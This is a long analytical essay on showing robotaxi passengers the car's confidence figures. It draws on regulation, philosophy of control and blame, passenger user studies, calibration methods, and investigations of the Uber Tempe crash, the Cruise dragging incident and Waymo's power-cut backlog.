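Under these rules, the system has to drive at least as well as a competent human. According to WAM, the forum also clarified about 90 existing regulations so that they still apply to automated vehicles, including those without traditional driver controls. Designers can therefore leave out the pedals and the wheel. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* adds that users must receive clear guidance on how the system works and its limits. A passenger can use this guidance to decide whether to ride in a snowstorm. Neither FIA nor WAM mentions a requirement to show her a live confidence figure.

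In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates journeys with a "user-in-charge", who resembles a fallback-ready user, from journeys without one. A user-in-charge must take over when the car requests it, and the car must give them enough time to prepare. On a journey without a user-in-charge, everyone on board is a passenger and a licensed operator is responsible for dealing with problems. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

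The British approach resembles the first two conditions for control because it imposes a duty to act only on people who have both the means and the time to do so.

### Control that nobody in the car has

If the passenger doesn't control the car, we can ask whether any human does. Philosophers have discussed this under the name "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it, which they called tracking and tracing.

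The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. A car approaching a person at the kerb meets this condition if it slows down because the person might step out, and would have slowed down less for a litter bin. The tracing condition requires that we can trace the system's behaviour to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects. That person might be an engineer or a manager, and needn't be in the car.

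On this account, meaningful control doesn't depend directly on a steering wheel. A driver can hold the wheel of a Level 2 car and still lack meaningful control because he doesn't understand when the system will fail. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel could be under meaningful control if its planner responds to the right reasons and someone at the company is responsible for the choices built into it, such as how much worse to rate a collision than braking unnecessarily.

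By this standard, the figure on the screen gives the passenger almost no control at the kerb. Tracking doesn't improve, because the planner responds to the 5% in the same way whether or not she can see it. Tracing doesn't improve either, because reading "5%" doesn't teach her what the car can do or make her responsible for what it does.

The passenger's own reasons do matter for the journey as a whole. In 2020, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio applied the account to cars and distinguished reasons by how close they are to the action. An intention to brake now is closer than a plan to get home safely. A robotaxi can ignore the passenger's momentary wish to brake and still serve her plan, but it serves that plan badly if it takes her into fog she would have avoided had she known the risk.

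One objection to this view is that it lets a company claim its engineers control the car in every sense that matters while the person inside is helpless. Passengers can reasonably want some control for themselves, even if the car would be equally safe without it. That is a reason to give them better controls, such as a reliable way to stop the car and get out, rather than a confidence figure they can't act on.

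### Blame for a passenger who knew

Suppose the woman steps out and the car hits her. An investigator finds that the screen had displayed "5% chance that she steps out" and that the passenger was looking at it. Pressing the stop button would have made no difference, but people may ask why the passenger didn't press it, which nobody would have asked if the screen hadn't shown the figure.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a similar pattern. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a complex automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

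Some experimental evidence supports the worry. In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues published studies in which people judged hypothetical crashes where a human and a machine shared the driving. When both made mistakes, people blamed the human more than the machine. The humans in those stories had driving duties, so the result may not extend to a passenger in the back seat. But a confidence figure might make the passenger look more like a driver, because it resembles a warning that she ignored.

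The three conditions for control also test whether it is fair to blame a passenger. We shouldn't blame her for failing to act if she had no useful action to take, no time to take it, or no way to tell from the figure that she should. The passenger at the kerb lacked all three. Blame would be fairer if she had used a button like the one in Avgousti's experiment to send the car past an obstacle. Passengers who want more real control should expect more responsibility, and some may prefer to have neither.

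The same worry applies to a car that asks a passenger for help. If the car in Peintner's simulator were a robotaxi and the passenger chose "drive through", the company could blame her for a resulting collision. Asking her which hospital entrance she wants carries no such risk. A company could therefore ask passengers only questions where a wrong answer would merely inconvenience them, and leave decisions about pedestrians to the planner or trained remote staff.

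The company could also keep live confidence figures off the screen and store them in the car's records, where investigators can read them. Supporters of showing confidence reasonably reply that a passenger who saw the figure is a witness the company doesn't control. If the figures stay hidden, the public has to rely on the records. EU rules require the data stored by a fully automated car to be protected against tampering. For each recorded event, the car must store what happened, the reason where appropriate, and the date, time and position. The software's confidence isn't on that list, so regulators would have to add it before the records could replace a passenger's account.

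## Whether a confidence figure calms or worries passengers

A confidence figure that gives passengers no control might still be worth showing if it calmed them, but not if it frightened them. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by giving people who can't drive the same rides with and without a probability on the screen and asking how they felt. The closest studies used wrong explanations, unstable labels or people with a decision to make, such as the participants in Peintner's simulator, who trusted the car less when they could see its confidence.

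### When the car describes the street wrongly

*A transparency paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) used a setting fairly close to a robotaxi ride. Its 39 participants wore virtual reality headsets and took three rides of about four minutes each through a simulated city. They sat behind a steering wheel but could not take over. The car announced what was around it and gave reasons for its manoeuvres, such as "Stopping because traffic light is red on my lane."

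On one ride, the announcements were vague. The car called pedestrians "road users", traffic lights "traffic signs" and any other moving object a "vehicle", so passengers couldn't catch it in a mistake. On another ride, they were specific and one of the 22 was wrong, because the car mistook another car for a van. On the remaining ride, they were just as specific, but 12 of the 24 were wrong. For example, the car called a pedestrian a cyclist and announced that a green traffic light was switched off.

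The car drove correctly on all three rides. During each ride, participants pressed a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe. After each ride, they rated their feelings on 7-point scales.

| Average | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Urge to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
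| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Anxiety was more than a point higher when half of the announcements were wrong, a significant difference from both of the other rides. But the average score of 3.93 is just below the middle of the scale, so the average passenger went from fairly calm to neutral. The vague ride was longer (330 seconds, against 256 and 274), so button presses are easier to compare per minute. Passengers pressed the button about 0.4 times a minute on each of the first two rides in the table and 1.1 times a minute on the third.

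One wrong announcement in 22 seems to have done no harm. But the error was minor, a car mistaken for a van, and passengers might have reacted differently if it had been about a traffic light.

The comparison between the vague ride and the mostly accurate one is weak evidence that vague explanations make passengers feel less safe. The difference was 0.04 points, and *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) calls the effect non-significant in the preprint's introduction, although the preprint's abstract claims that vague explanations "led to lower feelings of safety". The published abstract claims only that vague explanations did not make passengers feel safer.

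With only 39 people, a non-significant result doesn't mean that there was no difference. Perceived safety was 1.03 points higher on the ride with vague announcements than on the ride with many errors. This difference was not significant either, although a gap of 1.07 points between the two rides with specific announcements was significant. Each kind of announcement also had its own route, so the streets may account for some of the differences.

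These passengers heard wrong statements with no probabilities attached. If the car had said "probably a cyclist, 55%", they might have forgiven the mistake or worried about the low number as well. The experiment suggests that passengers judge the car partly by how well it describes the street, even when they can see it driving correctly.

*What Did My Car Say?* (2024), an experiment by Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. It compared accurate explanations with ones that contained smaller or larger errors. The errors lowered people's confidence in the car's driving, although the driving stayed the same.

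When the car's explanations contained small errors, the difficulty of the driving affected people's comfort with relying on the car more than when the explanations were accurate. With large errors, difficulty had no such extra effect, probably because the errors were bad enough by themselves. This complicates showing a confidence figure, which would tend to fall in difficult traffic, when passengers may be most sensitive to small flaws. However, people judged very poor explanations less harshly when the driving was difficult, perhaps because they thought the conditions excused the errors.

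### Three days with a display

A passenger who is nervous on her first ride may be relaxed by her tenth. In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley et al., 2025), 50 Americans watched an eight-minute video every morning and evening for three days. The videos showed real streets in Ulm, Germany, and participants imagined commuting in a car that needed no driver.

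Software coloured vehicles blue, pedestrians and cyclists red, and signs yellow. An icon above each pedestrian's head showed whether the software predicted that person would cross. It showed no percentages, so participants could see the uncertainty only through the software's mistakes and changes of label, which the researchers mostly left in.

Average trust rose from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.92 on the third, and perceived safety rose from 0.94 to 1.60 on a scale from −3 to +3. Jansen and colleagues take this as evidence that showing uncertainty can make people feel safer over time. But all 50 participants saw the display, so there was no comparison group. They also watched the same 2.5 km route six times, in alternating directions, and nothing went wrong, which alone could make people feel safer.

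Of the 25 participants who wrote comments, half of the total, 10 complained about wrong or unstable labels. The software marked a statue as a person and missed several people at a bus stop. Some icons flickered between crossing and not crossing, which made several participants anxious and gave one a headache.

A flickering icon can make a small uncertainty look large. Suppose the estimated chance that a pedestrian will cross wavers between 48% and 52%, and the icon changes at 50%. The icon keeps switching between "will cross" and "will stay", even though the estimate has hardly moved. A percentage would be calmer. An icon that changed to "will cross" only above 60% and back to "will stay" only below 40% would also be calmer, and the passenger wouldn't have to read a number.

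*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* included a group with no display. Its 74 participants took simulated rides on three days. Some kept the same display throughout. For others, software adjusted features such as the size and transparency of the graphics after they rated the previous version. None of the displays showed probabilities.

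Perceived safety hardly changed over the three days among people whose display stayed the same, but it rose from 1.4 to 2.2 on the same −3 to +3 scale among those whose display kept adapting, mostly between the first day and the second. The paper doesn't give separate daily results for the group with no display, so it can't fill the gap in Jansen's study.

Jansen's participants felt safer after three days with a display that worked the same way throughout, but those in the later study did not. This may be because Jansen's group spent 48 minutes watching real streets, whereas the later group took a three-minute simulated ride each day, plus some shorter ones on the first day. Jansen and colleagues also mention a simulator study by Large and others in which trust stayed stable over five days, so designers can't assume that familiarity will reassure nervous passengers.

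The adaptive display's success should worry supporters of transparency a little. The software looked for settings that people rated highly for trust, perceived safety and other qualities. If a company let such software adjust a confidence figure, and the figure made people uneasy, the software would probably learn to hide it.

### Why uncertainty is stressful

Uncertainty about a possible harm can be stressful even if the harm never comes. In *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans*, De Berker, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) had people learn how likely different images were to precede an electric shock. Three measures of stress (self-reports, pupil size and skin conductance) all tracked irreducible uncertainty, which is the uncertainty that remains even when someone knows the odds, as with a coin toss.

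For an event that either happens or doesn't, a simple measure of this uncertainty is

p × (1 − p)

where p is the probability of the event. It is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and falls towards zero as either outcome becomes certain. If a car's displayed confidence drops from 97% to 60%, the measure rises from about 0.03 to 0.24, close to its maximum. A passenger who believes the figure might therefore become much more tense, even if the car has already slowed down and is in no danger.

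This comparison is loose because the experiment's participants received real shocks, while a robotaxi passenger is very unlikely to be hurt. *Uncertain Drop vs. Socially Evaluated Cold Pressor* also links uncertainty with stress. It reports stronger physical reactions to an uncertain drop than to a standard stress test in which people hold a hand in very cold water while someone watches them. But a drop and cold water differ in many ways besides their predictability.

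The figure could also calm some passengers, depending on what they believed beforehand. Someone who thought the car had an even chance of failing to detect the pedestrian would be relieved to see "97%", but someone who had never considered that possibility might become less certain that the car had seen her.

A passenger at the kerb may be unsure what the pedestrian will do and what the car will do. A display of the car's plan may matter more for her comfort than the confidence figure, which is about the pedestrian, because she feels the car's movements. One of Omeiza's participants wanted explanations a few metres before the car stopped, to know that it was planning to stop. One of Jansen's participants wanted signals for turning and braking in order to feel safe.

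Lack of control can make uncertainty harder to bear. Another of Jansen's participants wanted to be able to take the wheel immediately and thought they would have panicked in a real car. The rider in Avgousti's experiment hardly used the buttons but found them reassuring, and a nervous passenger might likewise get more comfort from a stop button than from any confidence figure. A confidence figure without a useful control makes a passenger less comfortable, because it makes her more aware of a possible problem she can do nothing about.

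In Omeiza's experiment, passengers were significantly more anxious with 12 wrong announcements than with one, but their urge to take over was not significantly stronger. Some may have doubted that they could drive better than the car, and some may not have wanted to drive at all, since 11 of the 39 had no licence. A designer therefore can't assume that every anxious passenger wants to take over.

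### What people make of 95%

The figure can calm a passenger only if she understands it. *Uncertainty on Display* offers some evidence on how people read percentages, although its 26 participants were pedestrians who had to decide when to cross in front of a simulated car. In two of the four versions, the front of the car displayed "Pedestrian Detected" with either 90% or 20%. The researchers did not explain the number beforehand. When they asked about it afterwards, seven people said it meant confidence or certainty, six said it meant accuracy in detecting the pedestrian, and four had thought it was the car's battery level.

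Some participants said they wouldn't start to cross until the number reached 100%. One said that even 95% or 85% felt insecure. That single interview remark, about numbers the car never displayed, is weak evidence of how common the feeling is. But the reaction is understandable, because a 95% chance of surviving a walk across the road would be far too low.

A passenger could easily misread a confidence figure. Suppose she takes "95% confident" to mean a 95% chance of not hitting the pedestrian on the pavement ahead, and her route passes 50 pedestrians. The chance of passing all of them safely would be 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%, so she would have to expect a collision on most rides. After a few uneventful trips she would realise she had misread the number, but she still wouldn't know what it meant.

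A label such as "95% sure she will stay on the pavement" would prevent that mistake, though a passenger might still wonder about the other 5%. The screen could add "and slowing in case she doesn't", which is probably the most reassuring part of the message and would still make sense without the percentage.

Companies can't solve the problem by waiting until the figure reaches 100%. A person at the kerb may change her mind, so an accurate figure for what she will do next will rarely be 100%. If passengers relax only at 100%, accurate figures will rarely calm them, and the company will be tempted to round up.

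The pedestrians could use the number to decide whether to cross. One said they would cross at 90% and wait at 20%. A robotaxi passenger who finds 20% alarming has no comparable way to avoid the risk, so a low figure may well be more unpleasant for her than for a pedestrian.

### A thousand dips a year

People respond less to most warnings when nothing follows them. Suppose a commuter takes 500 rides a year and the car's displayed confidence dips twice on each ride. She would see 1,000 dips a year, almost all of them harmless. Even if one dip in 100,000 led to a crash, there would be a 99% chance that none of her dips that year did.

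She would be right to learn from this. A classic formula, Laplace's rule of succession, describes how someone who starts with no idea of the odds might do so. After n harmless dips, she should put the chance that the next one is harmful at

1 / (n + 2)

The estimate is 25% after one ride with two dips, about 8% after five rides, and about 0.1% after a year. Real passengers have some idea of how safe the car is before they ride, so their estimates would start lower, but they would still do most of their learning early. The worry would therefore be worst on the first few rides, when people decide whether to use the service again.

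Habituation can weaken the reaction further. People who live near a railway stop noticing the trains without ever learning that the noise is harmless. Passengers could likewise stop noticing a confidence figure that keeps changing. None of the experiments here tracked reactions to a confidence figure long enough to test this. The nearest evidence is the "cry wolf" effect among Tijerina's drivers. In the three-session study, people whose display never changed also found it less useful over the days, although it contained no warnings to get used to.

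Supporters of showing the figure face a problem whether or not passengers get used to it. If each dip makes the commuter uneasy for 20 seconds and she never gets used to it, she will spend more than five and a half hours a year worrying about events that come to nothing. If she does get used to it, she stops worrying but also stops taking in the information. Missing that information is dangerous for a fallback-ready user, but a passenger loses much less.

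People seem to gain confidence slowly from ordinary rides and lose some of it quickly when the car does something strange. Even after hundreds of harmless dips in the figure, the commuter may watch the next few closely if the car brakes hard after one. Some of Jansen's participants said they were growing more comfortable, but new errors revived their doubts, for example when the software labelled lights as signs in the evening videos.

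A company could show only the dips that matter, such as those where the car will stop or change its route. That would cut the 1,000 dips shown to perhaps a few dozen. But for each of those, the car could instead show a plain message like "Waiting for the road to clear", so the passenger would no longer need the figure.

### Passengers who want to know

Averages can hide large differences between people. If a confidence figure made half of all passengers a point calmer and the other half a point more anxious, average anxiety would not change, and a company that looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the figure had no effect.

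Anxiety ratings from Omeiza's passengers varied most on the ride with 12 wrong announcements, where the standard deviation was 1.68 points, compared with 1.20 on the ride with one. In their comments on that ride with 12, eight people mentioned feeling anxious, but seven mentioned feeling safe. A few cared more about the driving than the announcements, and praised the car for noticing obstacles and responding properly even if it misnamed them.

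They also disagreed about vague announcements. One person felt less anxious when the car said "vehicle" instead of "van", because it was always right. Six people called the vague announcements unintelligible. A cautious word such as "vehicle" can handle uncertainty without a number, since it is true even when the car can't distinguish a van from a bus, but some passengers will find it evasive.

Kaufman (2025), in *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*, argues against designing for an average rider. He writes that a grandmother and her 16-year-old grandson may need different information, and that both may need something different in a blizzard than on a sunny afternoon. Other studies support this. Colley's participants reacted differently to the same coloured path, and the adaptive software in the three-session study did not seem to settle on one design for everyone,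 although the study's records of the designs were incomplete.

Leaving the figure off unless a passenger turns it on would let people choose. But a nervous passenger may be the most likely to turn it on, then check it constantly and feel worse. She could turn it off again, but by then she would know that the car is sometimes unsure.

Passengers should be able to change the setting easily during the ride, and the company should explain it before their first ride. Someone on her first trip can't know whether the number will reassure her. A short recorded example would let her find out while the car is still parked.

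### When worry is justified

Supporters of showing confidence can reply that the figure should worry passengers when there is reason to worry, such as when the car can't tell whether a traffic light is working. Omeiza's passengers became more anxious, which was sensible because they heard the car get half of its descriptions wrong and didn't know that the researchers had made sure the errors would not affect the driving.

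The vague announcements would have sounded just as good if the car had been misidentifying half the objects in the street. A company that judged its displays only by how calm passengers felt might therefore prefer announcements too vague to be wrong. This is a strong reason not to treat low anxiety as proof of a good display.

Still, worry should be in proportion to the danger. There is a 5% chance that the woman at the kerb steps out, but only about a 0.01% chance of a collision if the car slows early. A passenger who mistakes the 5% for the chance of a collision overestimates the risk by a factor of 500, so her worry would not be justified even though the figure was accurate.

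Worry is also useful only when someone has time to act on it, and the two seconds at the kerb are too short. After a ride in which the car behaved strangely, a worried passenger may complain or stop using the service, and enough complaints may make the company fix the problem.

Suppose the car's confidence stays unusually low for ten minutes during a trip because a sensor is dirty, and the planner keeps the car driving slowly. The passenger has time to get out and might want to, so it would be wrong to keep her calm by not telling her about the problem. But she would learn more from the message "A sensor isn't working properly. The car is driving slowly and can drop you at the next safe place" than from a figure of 70%. The message would give her reason for some worry, an idea of how much to worry, and a way to act on it.

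### How far simulators can stand in for real rides

All of these studies used videos or simulators. Participants couldn't be hurt, which probably made them calmer than real passengers would be. Omeiza and Jansen both acknowledge that their participants felt no real motion. On the road, a passenger feels the car brake, and a low confidence figure might frighten her more if the car's motion also made her feel that something was wrong.

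Other features of the experiments probably make displays seem more important than they are. Participants had little to do except watch the road and listen to the car, and they knew that the researchers would ask for their opinion. Those in Omeiza's study were told to press a button if they felt anxious, which may have made them look for signs of anxiety. Real passengers talk, sleep and look at their phones, and many would miss most changes in a confidence figure.

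These biases work in opposite directions, and no one knows which is stronger, so the comparisons between displays are more believable than the absolute ratings. Frequent wrong descriptions plausibly make people more anxious in a real car too, but the average anxiety rating of 3.93 out of 7 may not hold there.

Robotaxi companies could test a confidence figure on real rides by showing it to a random half of their passengers and comparing comfort ratings, requests to stop and how many passengers ride again. The cars would drive the same way for both groups, so the test wouldn't make the driving riskier, but the company would have to watch for passengers who asked to stop in dangerous places.

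Such a test could detect small effects. If 60% of passengers normally ride again within a month, the company would need about 38,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a drop to 59%. A service that completes around 51,000 rides a day in California could probably recruit enough passengers within weeks. No company appears to have published a test like this.

The test would have to continue for months, because the figure might frighten people at first and bore them after many rides. The researchers would also need to follow passengers who stopped riding. If the most worried passengers left after a week, the average anxiety among the remaining passengers would be lower, and the figure would seem to have calmed them.

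## Whether the car can be relied on to handle its own uncertainty

A passenger who can't act on a confidence figure, and may not find it calming, has to rely on the car to handle its own uncertainty. This works only if the car's confidence is calibrated and its uncertainty reaches the planner. The car also needs a safe fallback for when it can't continue, and remote staff who answer its questions in time. Crash investigations and a power cut in San Francisco provide unusually detailed evidence of how this can go wrong.

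### Measuring calibration

Engineers usually measure calibration by grouping the software's outputs by stated confidence, then comparing each group's average confidence with the share of its outputs that were right. The average gap, weighted by group size, is called the expected calibration error. Here is an invented example with 1,000 detections.

| Average confidence | Detections | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
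|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 900 | 882 | 98% | 0 points |
| 80% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 40 | 16 | 40% | 20 points |

0.90 × 0 + 0.06 × 10 + 0.04 × 20 = 1.4 percentage points

A company could truthfully advertise an average error of 1.4 points even though its software is badly overconfident whenever it is unsure, because most detections are easy and the average mostly reflects those.

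The software could also be overconfident in some conditions even though the first row shows no gap. Suppose 100 of those 900 detections come from rainy nights, and the software gets 91 of them right, along with 791 of the other 800. The total is still 882, so the gap is still zero, but on rainy nights the software is wrong 9% of the time when its confidence implies 2%. Engineers can find this only by measuring each condition separately, which takes a lot more data. The table also leaves out any pedestrians the software missed altogether.

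A small calibration error can greatly affect the planner's decisions. If the car should brake at a 0.1% chance of hitting someone, as in the earlier example, an error of one percentage point is ten times the threshold. The average error doesn't show whether the estimates near 0.1% are accurate.

An inaccurate confidence score misleads both the planner and the passenger, but engineers can correct it before the planner uses it. In a common method called temperature scaling, they divide the network's raw scores by a constant they choose using data the network didn't train on. With two possible labels, dividing by 2 takes the square root of the odds. A confidence of 98% means odds of 49 to 1, so the corrected odds are 7 to 1, or 87.5%. The company could show passengers the corrected figure too, but passengers couldn't tell whether the correction was any good.

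### Calibration in unfamiliar scenes

This simple correction can work well. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reported that temperature scaling cut an image classifier's calibration error from about 16.5 percentage points to about 1.3. The images were small pictures of everyday things, not street scenes. *Can We Trust You?* (Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2019) studied a network that detects objects in lidar data for self-driving cars. The network's probabilities were also miscalibrated, and three corrections reduced the errors substantially, including on recorded drives from a different dataset.

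But engineers choose the correction using familiar data. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) tested image classifiers on pictures that were increasingly blurred, noisy or otherwise distorted. Calibration got worse with every method tested, and a method that did well on ordinary pictures often did poorly on distorted ones. Ensembles of several networks generally held up best.

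These results are several years old, and current driving software may do better. But robotaxi companies don't appear to publish calibration results for the software in their cars, so outsiders can't check. The older experiments still give a reason to distrust a 5% estimate for the woman behind her sheet of plywood, even if the software is well calibrated for ordinary pedestrians.

A planner is less vulnerable to misclassified objects if it doesn't rely too heavily on labels. A car has a reason to slow down for anything moving towards its lane, whether that is a pedestrian, a cyclist or a shopping trolley. The software in Uber's test cars lacked this protection.

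### Changing labels in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the software's output in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
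| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. But according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, each time the software changed its label for her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Although she was walking steadily across the road, it treated her as a newly detected object. The software assumed that an "other" object was stationary and that a vehicle or bicycle was following its lane. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal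 of crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and their operators had occasionally seen people do so.

The changing labels were a clear sign of doubt, which the software could have passed on to the planner. Instead, each new label replaced the last as if it were certain. A year earlier, McAllister and colleagues had described this kind of loss of information about uncertainty in a thought experiment about an oncoming car. The NTSB's timeline doesn't include any probabilities, so we can't tell whether the software's confidence in each label was calibrated. Calibration might not have mattered, because the pedestrian's successive positions would have shown that she was walking towards the car's lane even if the software never identified her.

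Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed. When Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version, the software recognised her as a pedestrian about 88 metres away and began to brake more than 4 seconds before the original impact. Uber ran this test itself. The newer version also included other changes, so we can't credit the improvement to the position history alone.

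The planner also missed the last chance to slow down. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber, worried about false alarms, had programmed it to hold off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, the car would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely, which was no longer possible. By a rough calculation, braking at the system's limit of 7 m/s² from the start of the emergency would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 23 mph, if the braking force had built up as quickly as Uber later allowed.

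### Whether a display would have helped the safety driver

The operator in the Uber car could steer and brake, and she had a duty to watch the road. If a confidence display could help anyone, it would probably have helped her, but the tablet in the car showed only the route and the car's movement.

The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a video, from 6 seconds until 1 second before impact. A silent confidence reading on the tablet would probably have made no difference. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice and respond to the woman the car hit.

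An audible alarm might have helped. The NTSB estimated that an operator who braked as hard as possible about 2 seconds before impact would have stopped in time. If she needed 1.5 seconds to look up and react, the alarm had to sound at least 3.5 seconds before impact. The label changed for the second time at 4.2 seconds, so an alarm triggered by that change would have been early enough. The car's actual alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

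But an alarm that sounded whenever a label changed twice would probably have gone off for many harmless objects, and the operator might have learned to ignore it, as some of Tijerina's drivers did. She already had reason to think nothing would happen, because on her previous pass along the same road, about 23 minutes earlier, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without consequence.

The alarm's usefulness would also have depended on which figure it used. A confidence figure for the object's label might have revealed the software's uncertainty about what the object was, but a figure for the chance of collision could have been falsely reassuring, because until 1.5 seconds before impact the software predicted that the object would stay out of the car's way.

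The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly, supervising its operators weakly and doing too little to prevent complacency. When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car and installed a camera system that alerted operators who looked away for several seconds. It also let the car brake in an emergency without the one-second delay. The NTSB's list of changes doesn't include a confidence display.

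### Pulling over with a pedestrian under the car

A car that detects it can't continue may still select the wrong way to stop. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 involving a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. A human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane. The robotaxi, which had nobody in it, hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped.

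About a twentieth of a second later, the car started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

The car pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that this term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which needn't be the least dangerous option available. Getting out of the traffic lane is often sensible if a sensor fails on a busy street, but when a person is under the car, the safest thing to do is stay still.

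A Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, engineers at the consultancy Exponent found that the car's software failed to locate her, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. It treated the crash as a side impact. Yet the software had correctly classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact, and one of the car's cameras had her feet and lower legs in view throughout.

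As in Tempe, the software lost track of someone it had already detected. But the Cruise car had a reason to wait even without knowing where she was. By the braking formula, if driving over a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute, the car should stay put whenever there is more than about a 0.1% chance that someone is underneath. The chance is surely far higher than that when a car has just hit something and has lost a pedestrian it was tracking moments earlier.

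Waiting would also have let people help. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within 5 seconds of the impact, and one reported seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet, but by then the car was already pulling over. A rule that kept the car still after any collision until a person had looked at the video might have prevented the dragging, with only a short delay.

Some of the car's safeguards did work. The woman's legs made a wheel slip, and the software detected that the car wasn't moving properly and stopped it. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. The software handled uncertainty about the car's movement better than uncertainty about the person, perhaps because engineers had planned for a slipping wheel.

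The car had also missed earlier chances to avoid hitting the pedestrian. Nearly 5 seconds before impact, its predictions for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but the software wasn't designed to account for that possibility. Exponent found that the car could have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. The car sent the braking command about half a second after she entered the lane.

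If there had been a passenger, she might have felt the bumps and realised that someone was under the car, without any help from a confidence figure. But a button for pulling over would not have helped, because the car was already pulling over. A passenger in that situation needs a way to make the car stay where it is.

### Too many questions at once

Remote staff can resolve a car's uncertainty only if enough of them are available to respond. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that a decision is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some of the waiting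 cars added to the congestion.

City officials described a bigger problem at a hearing on 2 March 2026. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. The 1,500 stalled cars don't contradict Waymo's figure of 7,000, which is the number of successful crossings.

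A simple calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars on the road and 8 remote staff, and each question takes 30 seconds to answer. The staff can answer 960 questions an hour. If each car normally asks once every two hours, they get 500 questions an hour and are busy about half the time. (These are invented numbers, not Waymo's.)

In a power cut, each car might need an answer after every 15 minutes of driving. The cars would send 4,000 questions an hour if they never had to wait, but the staff could answer only 960. Each car would get about one answer an hour, so it would drive for 15 minutes and then wait about 47. At any moment, roughly three-quarters of the fleet would be standing still. To keep up, the company would need about 34 staff, more than four times as many as it had, for an event that might happen once a year.

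In practice, the situation can be worse than this, because a stationary car gets in the way of others. A commentator writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Remote staff may need to move certain cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car's request separately.

Each car's caution may have been reasonable by itself. Asking a person to check a junction makes sense when the answer comes in 10 seconds, but much less sense when it takes an hour and an ambulance is behind the car. A planner that can ask for help should account for the current waiting time. If the wait is long, the car could pull over before it reaches the junction, or cross slowly when the way is clearly free.

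Hundreds of cars were also sending staff much the same query. A manager who knew about the power cut could have answered it once for all of them. Waymo's planned fix similarly gives its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, but staff will also check fewer of the cars' decisions. How much safety is lost depends on how often staff used to correct the cars, and Waymo's account doesn't include that number.

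Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems right, but the distinction matters little to someone stuck behind one of them. If the cars depend on remote staff to handle uncertainty, the number of staff is part of the cars' safety design. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the engineer Missy Cummings argued that regulators should control how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

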